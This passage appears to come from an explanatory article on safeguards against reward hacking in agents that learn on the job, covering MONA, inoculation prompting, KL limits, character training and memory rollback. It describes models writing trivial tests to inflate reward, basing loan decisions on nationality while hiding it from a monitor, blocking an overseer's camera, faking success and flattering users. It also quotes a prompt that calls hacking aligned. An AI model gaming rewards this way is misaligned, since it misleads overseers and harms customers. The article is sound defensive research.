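The shop gives up a useful training signal, perhaps its best one. It also has to act on the result, which OpenAI failed to do when its expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

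The check becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the survey has a random error of about one point, the best of 100 equally good checkpoints will score about 2.5 points above average by luck. When checkpoints do differ, choosing the top scorer also favours the one best at pleasing survey respondents. Using the survey to block bad checkpoints is safer than using it to rank acceptable ones.

### Combining signals, or waiting for better ones

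Combining several signals can expose gaming that raises only one of them. Suppose a customer's rating is 0.9 and a check of the payment record gives 0.2. The average of 0.55 may still look acceptable, but if the company uses the lower score as the reward, the agent gets only 0.2.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight where estimates disagree. It compares several estimates of an action's value, as well as the ratings of three simulated annotators. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and also worked in simulated robot control, but the experiments didn't include language agents. It assumes that the reward is least reliable where the estimates disagree. But with the broken kettle, all four signals on day 0 agreed and were wrong. Discounting rewards this way could also slow learning in unfamiliar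 situations, where an agent most needs to learn.

The balance between signals can also shift during training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores answers along several dimensions of preference, and a controller moves weight back to the other dimensions when training starts to favor one. Results kept improving with the controller but began to decline in the second or third pass through the data without it.

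If the shop had held back the reward for 14 days, it would have seen the complaint about the kettle before scoring the refund. To limit the delay in learning, the shop could wait only on tasks that move money and let the agent learn about tone and wording straight away. The shop would still count customers who never complain as satisfied.

### Limiting how far the model can move

Most reinforcement learning of language models already includes some limit on change. The training method raises:

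reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models assign probabilities to the same text. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference, so it learns less overall, including less about how to do the job.

The limit also depends on which version of the model is the reference. If the reference is always the previous checkpoint, and each update moves the model the same small distance in the same direction, a month of updates every five hours moves it 144 times as far as one update. The reference should therefore be a version that passed thorough tests.

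Even with a fixed reference model, a KL penalty limits how much an agent changes, regardless of whether the change is harmful. A booking agent can report a failed booking as a success by changing only a few words. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the models learned to hack their reward despite a KL penalty.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* instead applies the penalty to changes in the probabilities the model gives to the words of the prompt, leaving the answer free. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%, this kept them under 3% with no loss of accuracy. According to the paper, learning to hack involves a change in how the model represents the task. If the method works elsewhere, it would be unusually easy to adopt, since it needs no change to the reward. The evidence so far is from three tasks with known loopholes.

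### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

Some gaming takes several steps. For example, a support agent might word its first message so that the customer is less likely to report a problem later. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), proposes a way to stop training from rewarding this kind of gaming, even when nobody can detect it.

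Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it:

credit for step 1 = reward 1 + reward 2 + reward 3 + …

MONA credits a step only with its own reward and an overseer's approval:

credit for step 1 = reward 1 + approval 1

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can take as long as it needs. If the agent's first message corrupts a rating at step 3, that message gets no credit for the rating. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that looked sensible to the overseer.

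In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which those same tests scored. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the coding step easy. Its reward rose, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The MONA model earned less reward and did better on the hidden tests, although both had received exactly the same feedback. A company that compared only the rewards would have picked the wrong model. (The researchers had told the model to program badly at first, so that it had room to improve, which makes the test somewhat artificial.)

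In another experiment, the model had to summarise each loan application without mentioning nationality, then approve or reject it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, that model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's didn't.

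In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and scored twice, while the MONA agent did the task as intended. When approval was very unreliable, the agent had to plan more than one step ahead to succeed, but Farquhar and colleagues still found a planning length at which it solved the task without hacking.

MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step, so an agent can still flatter a user or falsely claim success. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend trying better monitoring first. MONA could also require a lot of oversight, since GitHub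 Copilot sessions average about 59 model calls and each might need its own approval.

The approval has to stay independent of results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval score came from letting a frozen model make the decision and measuring the outcome, and the gaming returned. This is awkward for an agent that learns on the job, because Silver and Sutton want rewards grounded in consequences. Waiting for the customer's complaint provides such a reward and exposes a hidden mistake in a refund, but it also rewards the agent for steering events towards a good score. A company could perhaps reward each step by judging it in advance, and use later outcomes only to decide which checkpoints to block.

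### Inoculation prompting: changing what the model learns from a hack

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns when it earns reward for cheating. During training, the prompt requests or permits the cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example prompt that tells the model hacking will help the developers find weak environments, and calls it "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The model learns to associate cheating with that instruction, so it should cheat much less after the developer removes the instruction. It should also be less likely to generalise from cheating to other misconduct.

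*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

Results vary a lot. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on almost every task during training, but almost never cheated after the instruction was removed. In coding experiments by *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which proposes a rival method, inoculated models still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the test prompt. They also lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added. Training a model on documents about hacking doesn't seem to replace the inoculation prompt, since *Shallow Beliefs* found that it failed to prevent wider misalignment.

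Inoculation can also leave the behaviour available to anyone who writes a similar instruction. Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type, and removed the token before release. They tested this by fine-tuning models on example answers, some of which gamed a metric. One Qwen model scored 78 out of 100 for gaming the metric without inoculation and 15 with the token, about the same as with an English instruction. But the token didn't work against sycophancy. The Qwen model endorsed users' wrong answers 30% of the time without inoculation, 27% with the token and 18% with an English instruction. An OLMo model got slightly worse with the token.

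The models in *Countdown-Code* cheated constantly during training. That is harmless with arithmetic puzzles, but a company can't invite a support agent that learns on the job to cheat real customers. Africa and Holmes describe a variant, recontextualization, that might avoid this problem. The model produces its answers under an instruction that discourages misconduct, and the training step then pairs those answers with an instruction that permits it. The agent could serve customers under its normal rules, and the company would add the permission only when calculating the update. But useful lessons might also become tied to the permission and be weaker without it.

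*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so that the model can learn to behave differently under a label for stricter evaluation. For example, a shop could label one reward "customer saw only the chat" and another "expert checked the payment". The paper tests the method in only two small experiments.

### Repeating character training

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving an agent a small amount of character training each day to keep its safety training from wearing off. Character training teaches a model to follow a consistent set of values, often from a written constitution.

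Repeating some of a model's original safety training works well against simple forgetting. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), training models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of attempts to make them break their safety rules from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original training, which added only 5% more data, brought the rate back to about 2%.

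But the chemistry material didn't reward unsafe behaviour. Character training does much less when the reward favours misconduct. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They taught versions of the model a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking those rules.

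In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests written in a particular format. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers 82% of the time and the character-trained versions 60%. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them. When training also kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some other prompts, the rate of harmful answers after 120 steps was 65%, so the extra reward slowed the change but didn't stop it.

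In the other experiment, the models trained in programming environments where they could cheat. The original model's hack rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained versions also learned to cheat, and rewarding adherence to the constitution throughout training didn't reduce the cheating. Monitors also caught a smaller share of their hacks than of the original model's. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that when models were trained on approval, even large amounts of safety data barely reduced the harm.

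Character training may do more to keep bad behavior from spreading to other tasks than to prevent it on the task where it is learned. The character-trained versions still cheated less than the original on written tasks, which were unlike the programming tasks they had trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to give bad health advice. Scores on three broad tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.36 points for an ordinary model and 0.10 for one previously trained on beneficial traits. On health questions, the earlier training reduced the decline by only 0.07.

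The timing of corrective data also matters. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), corrective data added after training restored lost abilities but eroded the behaviour the model had just learned, while the same data mixed in from the start preserved both. A daily session of character examples at the end of the shift might therefore erase some of what the agent learned that day, so mixing them into every update looks better. The examples should also include real work with tools, because *character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports that small models trained in chat showed less of their trained character when they ran as agents.

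### Readable memory and rollback

If an agent learns through written notes, a company can delete a bad lesson or restore an earlier version of the file. It can also write rules into the file, which costs almost nothing, but rules alone don't stop all gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* told models playing three puzzle games that hacking was forbidden, and some hacking continued.

Rollback has to cover everything the agent learned. *Layered Mutability* (2026) gave an agent a new description of itself that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. The researcher then restored the original, more careful description but kept the memories, and reports that some of the drift remained. A company that corrects its agent's instructions should therefore also check its memories.

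Restoring everything also discards the good lessons. If a shop takes three weeks to notice that its agent is giving out store credit, going back to the last good version loses three weeks of learning about products and suppliers. Separate notes let someone remove one lesson and keep the rest, but they have to identify the bad one, which Liang and colleagues found difficult. Neither method recovers payments the agent has already made.

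### Matching safeguards to signals

| Safeguard | Most useful for | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Random expert audits | Approval and completion flags, where records show what users can't see | Harm that appears later or only in totals |
| Testing every checkpoint | Any signal, for faults the tests cover | Slow or unexpected changes |
| A measure kept out of training | Approval, users' behaviour and business metrics | Faults that the measure also misses |
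| Combining signals | A signal that is easy to game alone | Mistakes that look good on every signal |
| Waiting for outcomes | Approval, closed tickets and sales | Customers who never complain, and steering over several steps |
| Limits on drift | Self-assessment, where long training can end in collapse | Small changes of wording that do harm |
| MONA | Ratings and flags that earlier steps can influence | Flattery and one-step fakes |
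| Inoculation prompting | Completion flags, where cheating may spread to other misconduct | Sycophancy, and often the cheating itself |
| Repeated character training | Forgetting caused by any signal | Habits that the reward keeps favouring |
| Readable memory with rollback | Corrections in words | Notes that look harmless, and actions nobody can undo |

The experiments on MONA, inoculation prompting, character training and model-based monitors all used constructed tasks. Companies have used simpler safeguards on products that learn from real users. Cursor tests each checkpoint of Composer, and OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o within about a day. Meta combined users' heart reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and limited how far its chatbot could drift.

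Most of these companies didn't measure what would have happened without the safeguard. Meta came closest. It compared three weights for the hearts and found that even a small weight made goodbyes more common.
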